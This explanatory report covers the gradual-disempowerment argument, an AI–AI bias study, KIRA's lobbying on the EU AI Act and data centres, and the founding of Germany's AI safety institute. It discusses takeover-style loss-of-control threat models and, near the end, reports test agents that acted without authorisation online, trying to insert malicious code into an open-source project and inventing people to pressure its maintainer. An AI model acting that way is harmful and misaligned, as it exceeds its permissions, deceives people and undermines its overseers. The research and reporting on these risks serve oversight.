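One reader commented on the announcement that the boundary between developers and a single AI is far harder and more lethal than all the others, because nobody knows how to build a very powerful AI that doesn't destroy the world. If that is right, work on the other boundaries can wait. The objection is strongest if one system will soon overpower everything else. But the Prague group also plans for an "ecosystem" of many AI services in which none is strong enough to take over, and the other boundaries matter much more in that case.

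### Hierarchical agency

A company pursues goals, and so do the people who work for it. Game theory has precise tools for analyzing interactions between agents on the same level, such as two rival companies, but offers much less for interactions between an agent and the larger agent it belongs to. The group calls this subject hierarchical agency and wants a "vertical game theory" for it.

The theory would have to describe cases such as a cult, which gets better at pursuing its goals as its followers learn to stop deciding for themselves and get worse at pursuing their own. In a milder case, a team and the company it belongs to may compete for the same employee's loyalty. Social choice theory, which includes the mathematics of voting, describes how individual preferences combine into a group's preference, but not how the group changes the individuals. Models of markets and traders describe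 both, but only for a narrow range of interactions.

People may have a similar structure inside them. In this invented example, three parts of one person rank the ways to spend an evening:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Part 1** | Work | Exercise | Rest |
| **Part 2** | Exercise | Rest | Work |
| **Part 3** | Rest | Work | Exercise |

If the parts vote on two options at a time, work beats exercise, exercise beats rest, and rest beats work, each by two votes to one. An AI assistant that tries to do what this person prefers has no right answer. It could create one by strengthening one part until the contradiction disappears, but that would change the person. The group suspects that many AI systems that seem aligned would have a reason to do this, and considers it dangerous.

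The theory has been slow to develop. A November 2024 essay was still titled *Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment*. The group has had more influence with an argument that needs no new mathematics.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) described how humans could lose control without any AI seizing power. The co-authors included Nora Ammann, who also worked for the British research funder ARIA, and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. A shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML that year.

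The first premise is that the economy, culture and states serve people tolerably well, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The second premise is that these systems also serve people because the systems depend on them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit treats this dependence as most of the explanation. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people.

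The economy needs people as workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI does the work, people lose both their wages and their influence as customers. A company that insists on human oversight will lose to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the trend have to follow it. There may be no warning from falling wages, because in a model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce in simplified form, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete.

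People could lose control even while getting richer. In an invented example, human needs and wishes direct 90 per cent of an economy, and this part grows by 2 per cent a year, while the part that AI systems direct grows by 20 per cent. After 20 years the human part is almost 50 per cent larger but makes up only about a quarter of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

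Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful ideologies could become. AI systems that write, recommend and read would remove that limit. An early and fairly harmless case is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out a similar character in models from other companies.

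States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less, and the same might be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would make refusal, and successful protest, less likely.

The next step in the argument is that these changes reinforce one another. If the state made up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living just when it had stopped depending on them. This would work only as long as the state stayed benevolent, which it would have less reason to do. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising.

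Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people everywhere could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and that this could lead to human extinction. They suggest measuring this loss, for instance through AI's share of GDP, and they consider limiting AI ownership of assets, taxing AI revenue and using AI delegates to represent individual people. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Companies have a reason to evade any limit that costs them money, and a country that imposes one alone may fall behind others.

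### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but was "very far from convinced". In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asked when humans had ever been in control. He also wrote that the paper gives no real argument that AIs will collude against people, and he thought American and Chinese AIs were unlikely to do so. This misses the main point, because a thousand companies that each replace their staff to keep up with the others would produce the same result without any agreement. His better reply is that he expects many people to own cheap AI and keep one another in check.

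Tom Davidson developed the point about ownership in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. Davidson accepts that most people might lose power this way, but doesn't see how the owners and rulers would lose theirs. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AIs are truthful, the AIs will warn them, and a group that small should be able to agree on a way out.

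Kulveit answered in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that keeping one's share of an economy during a radical technological change is hard. Duvenaud told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. As for rulers, Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a large institution is often closer to its servant. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. A government's AIs would likewise serve the government as an institution, and the humans at the top would approve what the AIs proposed.

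The example of the king is weaker than it looks. Another reader pointed out that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind. That history is closer to a violent takeover followed by surrenders than to a gradual loss of power.

Davidson argued that people with money decide what culture gets made, and that people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly and few others will imitate them. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it influences what they will pay for. As an example, he said that anonymous accounts run by people with very little money in India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people would own the AIs that produce the culture.

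Much of the disagreement comes from the word "aligned". Kulveit claims that the danger remains even if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and doesn't resolve conflicts among those wants in an egregiously bad way. He agrees that the danger disappears if "aligned" means that AI carries out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole. Davidson thinks even the weaker kind of alignment would remove most of the danger. A participant in the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* made a related point by comparing a fully obedient AI to prosthetic legs that make their user more capable, though such an AI helps only the people who get it.

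Davidson estimated that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But when he tried to build the strongest version of the argument, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, companies stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, people adopt ideologies that justify what competition makes them do, and the minority who see the problem control too little wealth to matter.

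In their published exchange, Kulveit and his most detailed critic agree that most people could lose influence once nobody needs their work. The further claim that everyone could lose influence is less well supported, because it relies mainly on analogies.

### Why wouldn't people resist?

Davidson suggested postponing much of the work until the problem is visible and better AI can help, because a slow process leaves time to react. Kulveit and colleagues had argued that the process damages the means of reacting, such as elections, protest and public debate.

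In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague, finds their picture of society too passive. He writes that in such scenarios feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. He expects AI to provoke movements and counter-movements, and thinks the largest upheaval may come from the expectation of very powerful AI, before the technology exists. He calls this a "social singularity".

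The criticism of the scenario is fair, since Kulveit and colleagues devote far more space to what pushes people out than to what might counter it. The possibility of resistance makes a smooth decline less likely and gives campaigners more reason to think they can affect the outcome. It doesn't make the future safe, because a violent conflict over AI could also end badly.

### Follow-up work in 2026

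Much of the 2026 work on the idea tried to define the problem more precisely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and change its goals. Humanity can lose that capacity through many small decisions to delegate, each of them reasonable. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments focus on visible emergencies, so they give little attention to a slow loss of economic influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the concept to armed forces and notes that the concept still needs a formal framework.

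*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) provides one for a single person who takes advice from an AI. Its index is

disempowerment = value attainable without the AI − average value attained with it,

where the person's original goals determine both values. Suppose someone could reach 60 points alone. If following the AI's advice leads to 45 on average, the index is 15. If it leads to 80, the index is −20 and the person has gained. The index covers people who keep their goals but lose the ability to reach them. It leaves changes in the goals themselves for later work, so it doesn't yet capture the cultural part of the Prague argument, in which AI changes what people want.

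*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots and suggests how individual cases might add up. If people who work with AI produce things that fit human values less well, but do it faster and more cheaply, they could still displace people who work without it. A growing share of important work would then drift away from what people value.

### Do language models prefer text by language models?

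Kulveit and Gavenčiak also took part in an experiment on one way AI could disadvantage people in the economy. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model choosing between two offers favours the one that a model has described. Walter Laurito works at a computer science research centre in Karlsruhe.

The team collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models then wrote their own versions. For products, the models worked from a list of features with the sales prose removed. For papers, they got the full text without the abstract, and for films, only the title and year. The same five models then chose between the human and the machine version of each item. They saw every pair in both orders and were not told who had written which.

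A model might prefer machine-written text because the text is better. The team therefore gave people the same choice and counted as bias only how much more often the models chose the machine-written version than people did. The table shows how often each group chose it.

| Text | People | Models | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, described by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
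| Papers, described by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Films, described by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Products, described by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers, described by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films, described by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The gap is very large for products and modest elsewhere. If shops, employers and journals use such models to sort offers, people may have to pay for AI writing help to get a fair hearing, which the team calls a "gate tax". More speculatively, AI agents might eventually trade mostly with one another, which would be one route to the economic part of gradual disempowerment.

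The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. It used only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, with no money at stake. *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) suggested that the models might be reacting to style and that some of the machine-written texts might be better than amateur human ones. *Reply to Yu et al.* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) answered that professionals often write product descriptions and that scientists take great care over their abstracts. It also argued that a reaction to style would harm people just as much, but agreed that the human test should be larger. The models tested are old, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

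Some models also tend to pick whichever text comes first, or second, and this can hide a preference. If a model decides a share f of cases by position, and picks the machine-written text in a share q of the rest, then showing every pair in both orders gives

observed preference = 0.5 × f + q × (1 − f).

With f = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the result is 58 per cent, even though the model strongly prefers machine-written text when its choice depends on the content. The models' real preference could therefore be stronger than the table suggests.

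*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data, which include 21,828 valid choices, to test whether each model favours its own writing in particular. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6), so there may be none. The study would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more. For product descriptions, every model chose GPT-4's over the human ones in at least 77 per cent of cases.

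A shared preference is the more worrying result for the Prague argument, because the preferences of competing models might partly cancel out if each model favoured only its own text. Models from different companies instead have similar preferences without any coordination, much as Goel and colleagues in Tübingen found that they make the same mistakes.

The result may not hold for other kinds of text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested models that screen job applications. According to its abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), the models preferred CVs they had written to those written by humans or other models, even when the content was of equal quality. If models have the same preferences, an applicant can use any good one for help, but if each prefers its own writing, the applicant has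 to guess which one the employer uses.

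## KIRA and Germany's 2023 stand on foundation models

KIRA is a think tank in Berlin that tries to influence German and European policy on advanced AI. It started work in 2023, the year Germany, France and Italy tried to keep binding rules for foundation models (now called general-purpose AI models) out of the AI Act. KIRA argued for binding rules and the Act contains them, but many larger organisations wanted them too, so KIRA's contribution is hard to isolate.

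### A small registered lobbyist

KIRA stands for Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen, or Centre for AI Risks and Impacts. Daniel Privitera founded it and runs it. Anton Leicht, who worked for a member of the Bundestag (the German parliament) until the end of 2022, lobbied for KIRA from the beginning. The philosopher Philip Fox joined later.

Organisations that lobby the Bundestag or the government must publish figures on their staff and money. KIRA's figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are in the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively). Lobbyists report money in bands of €10,000 and name only their larger donors.

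| | March–December 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time posts in lobbying | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| Spending on lobbying | €20,001–30,000 | €40,001–50,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| All donations | €70,001–80,000 | €140,001–150,000 | €170,001–180,000 |
| From the GTR Foundation | €30,001–40,000 | €30,001–40,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| From Reinhard Wiesemann | €10,001–20,000 | €50,001–60,000 | €30,001–40,000 |
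| From Joel Richard | not listed | €40,001–50,000 | not listed |
| From the Mercator Stiftung | not listed | not listed | €10,001–20,000 |

KIRA received no public grant above €10,000 in any of these years. In 2025 the GTR Foundation gave between 61 and 71 per cent of KIRA's donations, so KIRA depends heavily on a single donor.

KIRA's first accounts, *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2023* (2025), begin on 15 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. KIRA took in about €89,400 that year, mostly from donations, and spent €35,200. Staff cost €15,190, far too little to pay two people full-time from March, so they probably worked for low pay or for only part of the period.

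### The joint paper of November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding duties for everyone who developed foundation models. Spain, which was chairing the Council (where the member states negotiate), proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models. These would require attempts to break the models' safeguards before release and outside audits afterwards. Industry had opposed such rules for months. In June, companies and associations had signed the *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023), which asked for the draft law to be revised. The signatories included Daniel Abbou of the German AI Association.

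The negotiations broke down on 9 November. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), several member states spoke against any rules for foundation models at a technical meeting, which Parliament's representatives reportedly ended two hours early.

On 18 November Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper. It called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Under the plan described in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, covering intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, and companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code.

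Both Germany and France had a national AI company to protect. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the German government enthusiastically championed Aleph Alpha, a model developer with money from the software company SAP and the engineering company Bosch. Cédric O, a former digital minister close to President Macron, co-founded France's Mistral and led its lobbying. The law firm Taylor Wessing also attributed the governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies.

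### Should the law cover models or only their uses?

The governments argued that AI is dangerous because of how people apply it, and that rules for the underlying model fit badly with the AI Act, which regulates most systems according to their use. Schwartmann (2023) made this argument in a talk on 15 December 2023, and also argued that nobody can train a foundation model so well that it never produces anything unlawful, and that the maker of a hammer is not responsible when someone commits murder with it.

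The hammer is a poor comparison because its buyer can see what it does, while a company that builds a medical or recruitment tool on someone else's model can't inspect the training data. A fault in the model may also affect every product built on it. Jascha Bareis objected in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the joint paper would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller businesses and public agencies.

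The German AI Association (2023), the country's largest AI industry association with more than 400 companies, partly agreed. In a statement of 30 November, it supported the three governments. But because many of its members built products on other companies' models, it wanted developers to give them enough documentation to comply with the law. It warned that these businesses would otherwise face liability they could not manage. They might then prefer suppliers rich enough to cover their customers' legal costs, which would strengthen the biggest developers.

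The association also feared that expensive obligations would put European developers at a disadvantage and force them to reveal trade secrets. One proposed solution was to apply the rules only to the largest providers, which were mostly American. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the governments rejected this because customers would then trust the smaller European providers less. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the complaint about costs, since it implies that being regulated helps a company win customers. Not all small companies opposed regulation. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) lists the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, among the supporters of rules for foundation models.

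The German AI Association made a better argument about the stricter tier. It argued that sorting models by how much computation was used to train them was impractical and inflexible. The final law still uses a computation threshold, but the Commission can depart from it.

The plan for self-regulation was the weakest part of the governments' position. Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. That was a little unfair, because the joint paper did allow sanctions for repeat offenders. But The Decoder reported that the code would bind only companies that signed it, so a company could avoid any penalty by not signing. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, pointed out that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for users of the models, which was exactly what Parliament was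 asking for.

### Letters to Berlin

The joint paper provoked a week of protests. In a letter of 26 November, Atomium, a European organisation for science, media and democracy, urged the leaders of the three countries to regulate AI companies instead of letting the companies regulate themselves (Euronews, 2023). The next day Amnesty International told the three governments to stop delaying the negotiations, while six technology and industry associations complained about unclear definitions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

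On 28 November AI experts wrote to the German government, warning that people would regard the Act as a "historic failure" if it left out foundation models. Bareis quotes the letter without naming its organisers or signatories, and KIRA doesn't mention it in its register entries, so the letter can't count as evidence of KIRA's influence.

### The December compromise and Germany's approval

In late November the Commission had proposed a compromise that avoided the term "foundation model". Under it, developers of particularly powerful general-purpose models would have to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer called the compromise "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's demands and thought the talks might well run into 2024.

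The negotiators still reached a deal in December, and it included binding transparency and evaluation duties for providers of general-purpose models. In the final Act, the heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

The three governments lost on the main question, because these duties are legally binding and carry fines. But the voluntary Code of Practice and the first year without enforcement resemble proposals in their paper. Aleph Alpha and Mistral, whose interests the governments had defended, both signed the Code.

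Germany still had to approve the deal in the Council. KIRA urged the government to do so, but more influential groups were also writing to it. On 26 January 2024 the country's cultural, creative and media industries, which had over 1.2 million core workers by the economics ministry's estimate, sent the government an open letter, *AI Act* (2024). Meyer had reported that the creative sector wanted rules for foundation models largely to make developers disclose where their training data came from. Germany approved the deal. Rejecting it could have delayed the law beyond the European elections of June 2024, after which a new Parliament and Commission would take over.

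### How much of this was KIRA's doing?

KIRA states in the Lobbyregister that it argued for bringing general-purpose AI into the Act, with transparency and evaluation duties for providers and not only for users. The December deal contained such duties, but KIRA doesn't claim to have caused this. It first registered on 2 January 2024, after the deal, and the April 2024 version of its entry doesn't yet mention its efforts to win German approval.

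The outcome is easy to explain without KIRA. Parliament already wanted binding rules before the dispute began, Spain and other member states supported them, and the Commission proposed a compromise. The United States had just ordered developers to report safety tests of their foundation models, which made it harder to argue that Europe would be regulating alone.

KIRA was also tiny. Bareis cites an estimate that large technology companies spent over €97 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, more than 3,000 times what KIRA spent on lobbying in 2023. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the companies lobbied on many laws and KIRA mainly on one. A well-timed conversation with an official can matter more than money, and Leicht knew the Bundestag from the inside. But KIRA has published no example of a minister or official who changed position because of it.

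KIRA's role in implementing the law is easier to show. Privitera was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's safety and security chapter. Privitera also led the writing of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Fox co-authored.

### More data centres for Germany

KIRA has since lobbied for a German AI security institute and for many more data centres, the latter a less predictable cause for a group concerned with AI's risks. In September 2025 it sent a study to the chancellery, five ministries and members of the Bundestag, as part of a consultation on Germany's data centre strategy. The economist Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, co-wrote the study.

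Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025) estimated in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* that Germany had under 2 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and they expected its share to fall. They measured capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Jupiter, the country's largest AI supercomputer, has about 24,000 H100 equivalents, compared with about 275,000 for Colossus, which belongs to the American company xAI. The largest centre planned in Germany would have 100,000, and the biggest announced projects abroad would have at least 50 times as many.

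The study estimates that Germany will need about 4.3 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028 to use AI and train specialised industrial models. A modest strategy would meet 20 per cent of that demand with domestic capacity, and a medium one would meet 80 per cent. The most ambitious strategy would add enough capacity for Germany to train and run its own frontier models.

| Strategy for the end of 2028 | H100 equivalents | Electrical power | Public money needed |
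|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in key sectors | 850,000 | 0.8 GW | Low tens of billions of euros |
| Use AI throughout the economy and administration | 3.4 million | 3.4 GW | Mid tens of billions |
| Also develop frontier models | 6 million | 5.9 GW | Low hundreds of billions |

All projects known at the time would have brought Germany to 225,000 at most, about a quarter of what even the modest strategy required. Fox and colleagues therefore recommended special zones where a data centre would automatically get its permit unless the authority objected within, for example, three to six months. They also wanted the chancellery to coordinate the expansion, as the German AI Association, KIRA's opponent in 2023, had already proposed.

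The only one of the six main recommendations that is clearly about safety is that data centres running frontier models should be able to withstand hackers working for foreign states, because anyone who copies a model's parameters also gets its abilities. Fox and colleagues found that no data centre yet met this standard. The rest of the plan could make AI riskier if it added another competitor to the race. They reply that Germany could develop its own models to its own safety standards, but competition would put those standards under pressure too.

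In March 2026 the government set a target of at least quadrupling AI capacity between 2025 and 2030, according to The Star's *Germany aims to quadruple AI processing capacity by 2030* (2026). Rinke and Burger (2026) cite the industry association Bitkom's estimate that AI data centres in Germany had 530 megawatts at the end of 2025. Four times that is about 2.1 gigawatts, between KIRA's modest and medium strategies but two years later. The comparison is rough because Bitkom must have counted capacity differently. By KIRA's ratio of about a million H100 equivalents per gigawatt, 530 megawatts would already be more than twice the capacity KIRA expected from all known projects.

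### *Europe 2031*

Fox also co-wrote *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe misjudges AI and loses control of its future. The 18,000-word story came out on 11 June 2026, according to Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Its authors, most of them Dutch, German or British, wrote in a personal capacity and mainly in their free time, so it is not an official KIRA publication. But according to Europe 2031's *About* (2026), Leicht's advice heavily shaped the plot, and Privitera was among those who gave help and feedback. The story's format comes from *AI 2027*, an American scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI.

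Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes a scenario in which Germany and France propose a law in 2027 requiring public bodies to use European AI for critical work. A powerful open model then sets off a wave of ransomware attacks, and organisations that have already switched to weaker European systems can't defend themselves. In 2029 the United States begins to ration access to frontier AI by country, and most of Europe loses half the computing capacity it rents from American companies. An American AI company buys up struggling European carmakers in 2030 and turns their plants into robot factories. In 2031 the United States demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. Europe must then become an American protectorate, side with China or accept isolation.

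The authors conclude that Europe should try to make itself indispensable to others instead of half-heartedly pursuing self-sufficiency. Europe holds about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with America's 80 per cent, and they think its current response is ten to a hundred times too small. They recommend huge investment in data centres and chips, partly with American companies, and an alliance with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan. They also think Europe should make it easier for companies to adopt AI, support the workers it displaces, and concentrate on robotics and industrial AI.

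They doubt that Europe can still compete in large language models. Eight months earlier, the KIRA study that Fox co-wrote had presented home-grown frontier models as an expensive but robust option.

The scenario gives little space to AI safety. Its authors believe there is a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, in the worst case causing human extinction, but argue that a weak Europe could do nothing to prevent it. Newspapers including the *Guardian* and *Die Zeit* covered the scenario. In Berlin, 206 people attended an evening with Fox, according to AI Safety Berlin's *Getting European AI Right*.

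Critics worry about who would benefit from the recommendations. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* argues that American companies and the American government are already using Europe's technological weakness to press for deregulation, and quotes a warning that Europe could end up as only a market. *Europe 2031* strongly supports the Code of Practice, so deregulation is not its aim. But the objection is serious for its plan to bring in American data centre operators under European jurisdiction with guaranteed access to frontier AI, because a Europe as weak as the one in the story would struggle to get those terms.

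The plot also depends on a long series of events. If it had five turning points, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have only about a 17 per cent chance of happening. The authors say they are not making a prediction and ask readers to judge whether this kind of future is plausible. Europe's dependence on American computing capacity is real enough to make it plausible, but the story is much weaker evidence that the five recommendations would work, because none of its characters tries them.

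## How Germany came to found an AI safety institute

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany joined nine other countries and the EU in recommending that states set up AI safety institutes. Germany took two more years to decide to set up its own. KIRA lobbied for an institute for much of that time, and the government has adopted some of what KIRA asked for. By the time of the decision, industry associations and publicly funded researchers also wanted an institute.

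### KIRA's proposal

KIRA made an early appeal in October 2024, *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, in which Privitera and Leicht (2024) complained that other countries were quickly building AI security authorities and recruiting top technical people while Germany showed far too little determination.

Five months later KIRA had a definite plan. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI security institute"), pointed out that Germany and Italy were the only signatories of the Seoul statement still outside the international network of institutes. The article came out on 17 March 2025, between a federal election and the formation of a new government. KIRA sent it that day to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries then responsible for digital affairs and the economy, according to its Lobbyregister entry, *AI Security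 Institute* (2025). The entry does not list the interior ministry, which now shares responsibility for the institute.

Fox and Leicht argued for a German institute on national security grounds. Without experts of its own, they argued, Germany would have to rely on the United States and Britain to share their findings in time, and might not be able to judge what they shared. The EU's AI Office could not substitute for German experts, because national security is outside its mandate. Their proposed institute would spot new trends in AI early, advise the government on AI and national security, and do technical research on threats that AI makes possible.

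They recommended a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation. They suggested a budget of about €60 million a year. In the Lobbyregister, KIRA also asks for an exemption from the limits on public pay and, in the longer run, access to classified material.

Academics were making similar appeals. Fox and Leicht mention an open letter in which German AI experts called for an institute. Pralle and colleagues report that a group of researchers proposed a broader design in October 2025. This was probably the concept for a German AI Safety Institute ("DAISI") described in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of the research centre DFKI wrote the concept with colleagues from CISPA, Oxford and Freiburg. Baum wanted the institute to be a "roof" that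 connects existing authorities, scientists, AI companies and standards bodies, rather than another research centre.

### The alarm over Claude Mythos

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos, could uncover vulnerabilities in operating systems, and delayed the release. DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reports that the German government at first had no access to the model. Britain's institute had access, and CERTAIN describes it as the only government body outside the United States that took part in the release. Until then, the lack of a German institute had been mainly an embarrassment at international meetings. Now German officials had to ask Anthropic about a model that might threaten German computers, while British officials could examine it.

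Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writes that the plan for an institute gained wider attention in Germany during a public debate over whether attackers might use Mythos against the financial system. This debate explains the attention better than it explains the decision to found the institute. There is stronger evidence that Mythos itself mattered to the government, because the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, named it as an example of the models that the institute should test quickly.

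The National Security Council approved the institute on 8 June 2026. The coalition had created the council the year before to respond to crises, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs it. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's aim as assessing how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany.

A week later, journalists asked the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, about the US government's decision to block access to Anthropic's models for finding software vulnerabilities. He said in DPA's *Minister* (2026) that countries unable to help shape the technology could soon be "among the victims".

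### What opened in Berlin

The institute, DE-AISI, began work in Berlin on 31 August 2026 without a photo call or fanfare, as dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) noted. It is a "virtual" institution for now, with a core drawn from two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA). Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) explains that the BSI covers cybersecurity and the BNetzA covers safety more broadly. The digital and interior ministries are jointly responsible for the institute.

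DE-AISI evaluates advanced models, analyses their effects on security and advises the government. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order companies to hand over their models or make them safer. It is first studying what leading models can do in cyberattacks and, increasingly, loss of control. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), an unsigned article on a company website, reports that the digital ministry justified the launch partly by citing recent incidents and increasingly concrete risks of loss of control.

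The two agencies were already exchanging technical information with institutes in Britain and France and with the AI Office. Germany's joint statements with Britain and France indicate that DE-AISI is to join the international network. Wildberger named the British institute as the model, but the German one so far looks more like the French one, which brings together four existing organisations without forming a separate legal entity.

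The digital ministry has promised a second phase with more subjects and more capacity. But on 27 October the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding.

### What became of KIRA's proposals

| KIRA's proposal | Position at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|
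| A scientific adviser without regulatory powers | Adopted |
| A narrow focus on national security | Largely adopted for the first phase, but the second is to be broader |
| A clear division of labour with the BNetzA | Not adopted so far, since the BNetzA is part of the core |
| A federally owned company like SPRIND | Postponed |
| Freedom from public pay limits | Postponed, since it depends on the legal form and a new law |
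| Access to classified material | Open, and KIRA wanted it only in the longer run |
| About €60 million a year | No long-term budget |

The government has not publicly refused any of this. It adopted items that cost little and had wide support, and postponed others that need money or legislation. The BNetzA's role comes closest to a defeat for KIRA. Fox and Leicht had specifically warned against mixing the institute's work with the BNetzA's, because they expected companies to be more open with an adviser that does not also supervise the market.

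### Why pay affects access to models

DE-AISI cannot compel companies to show it unreleased models, so it has to give them a reason to do so. The position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, claims that developers give the British institute access to their models because they benefit from its expertise. If so, access depends on hiring people whom AI companies also want to employ.

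German law makes that difficult. The *Besserstellungsverbot* bars bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's finding that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45 per cent since 2023.

SPRIND can get round the rule because a 2023 law lets it decide for itself to pay more where there are compelling reasons. It can also carry 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation over into later years. For an institute with €60 million a year, that would be €18 million it did not have to spend by December, which would help in a field where research priorities can change within weeks.

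SPRIND has these freedoms by statute, so DE-AISI would not gain them automatically by becoming a company. The change would also not guarantee the scientific independence KIRA wants, because the government would be the only shareholder, would appoint the director and could issue instructions.

Skilled staff also matter after a company has granted access. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute's own team discovered and disclosed the incident. Wählisch concludes that DE-AISI will need strict limits on what agents can reach, continuous monitoring and independent reviews of serious incidents.

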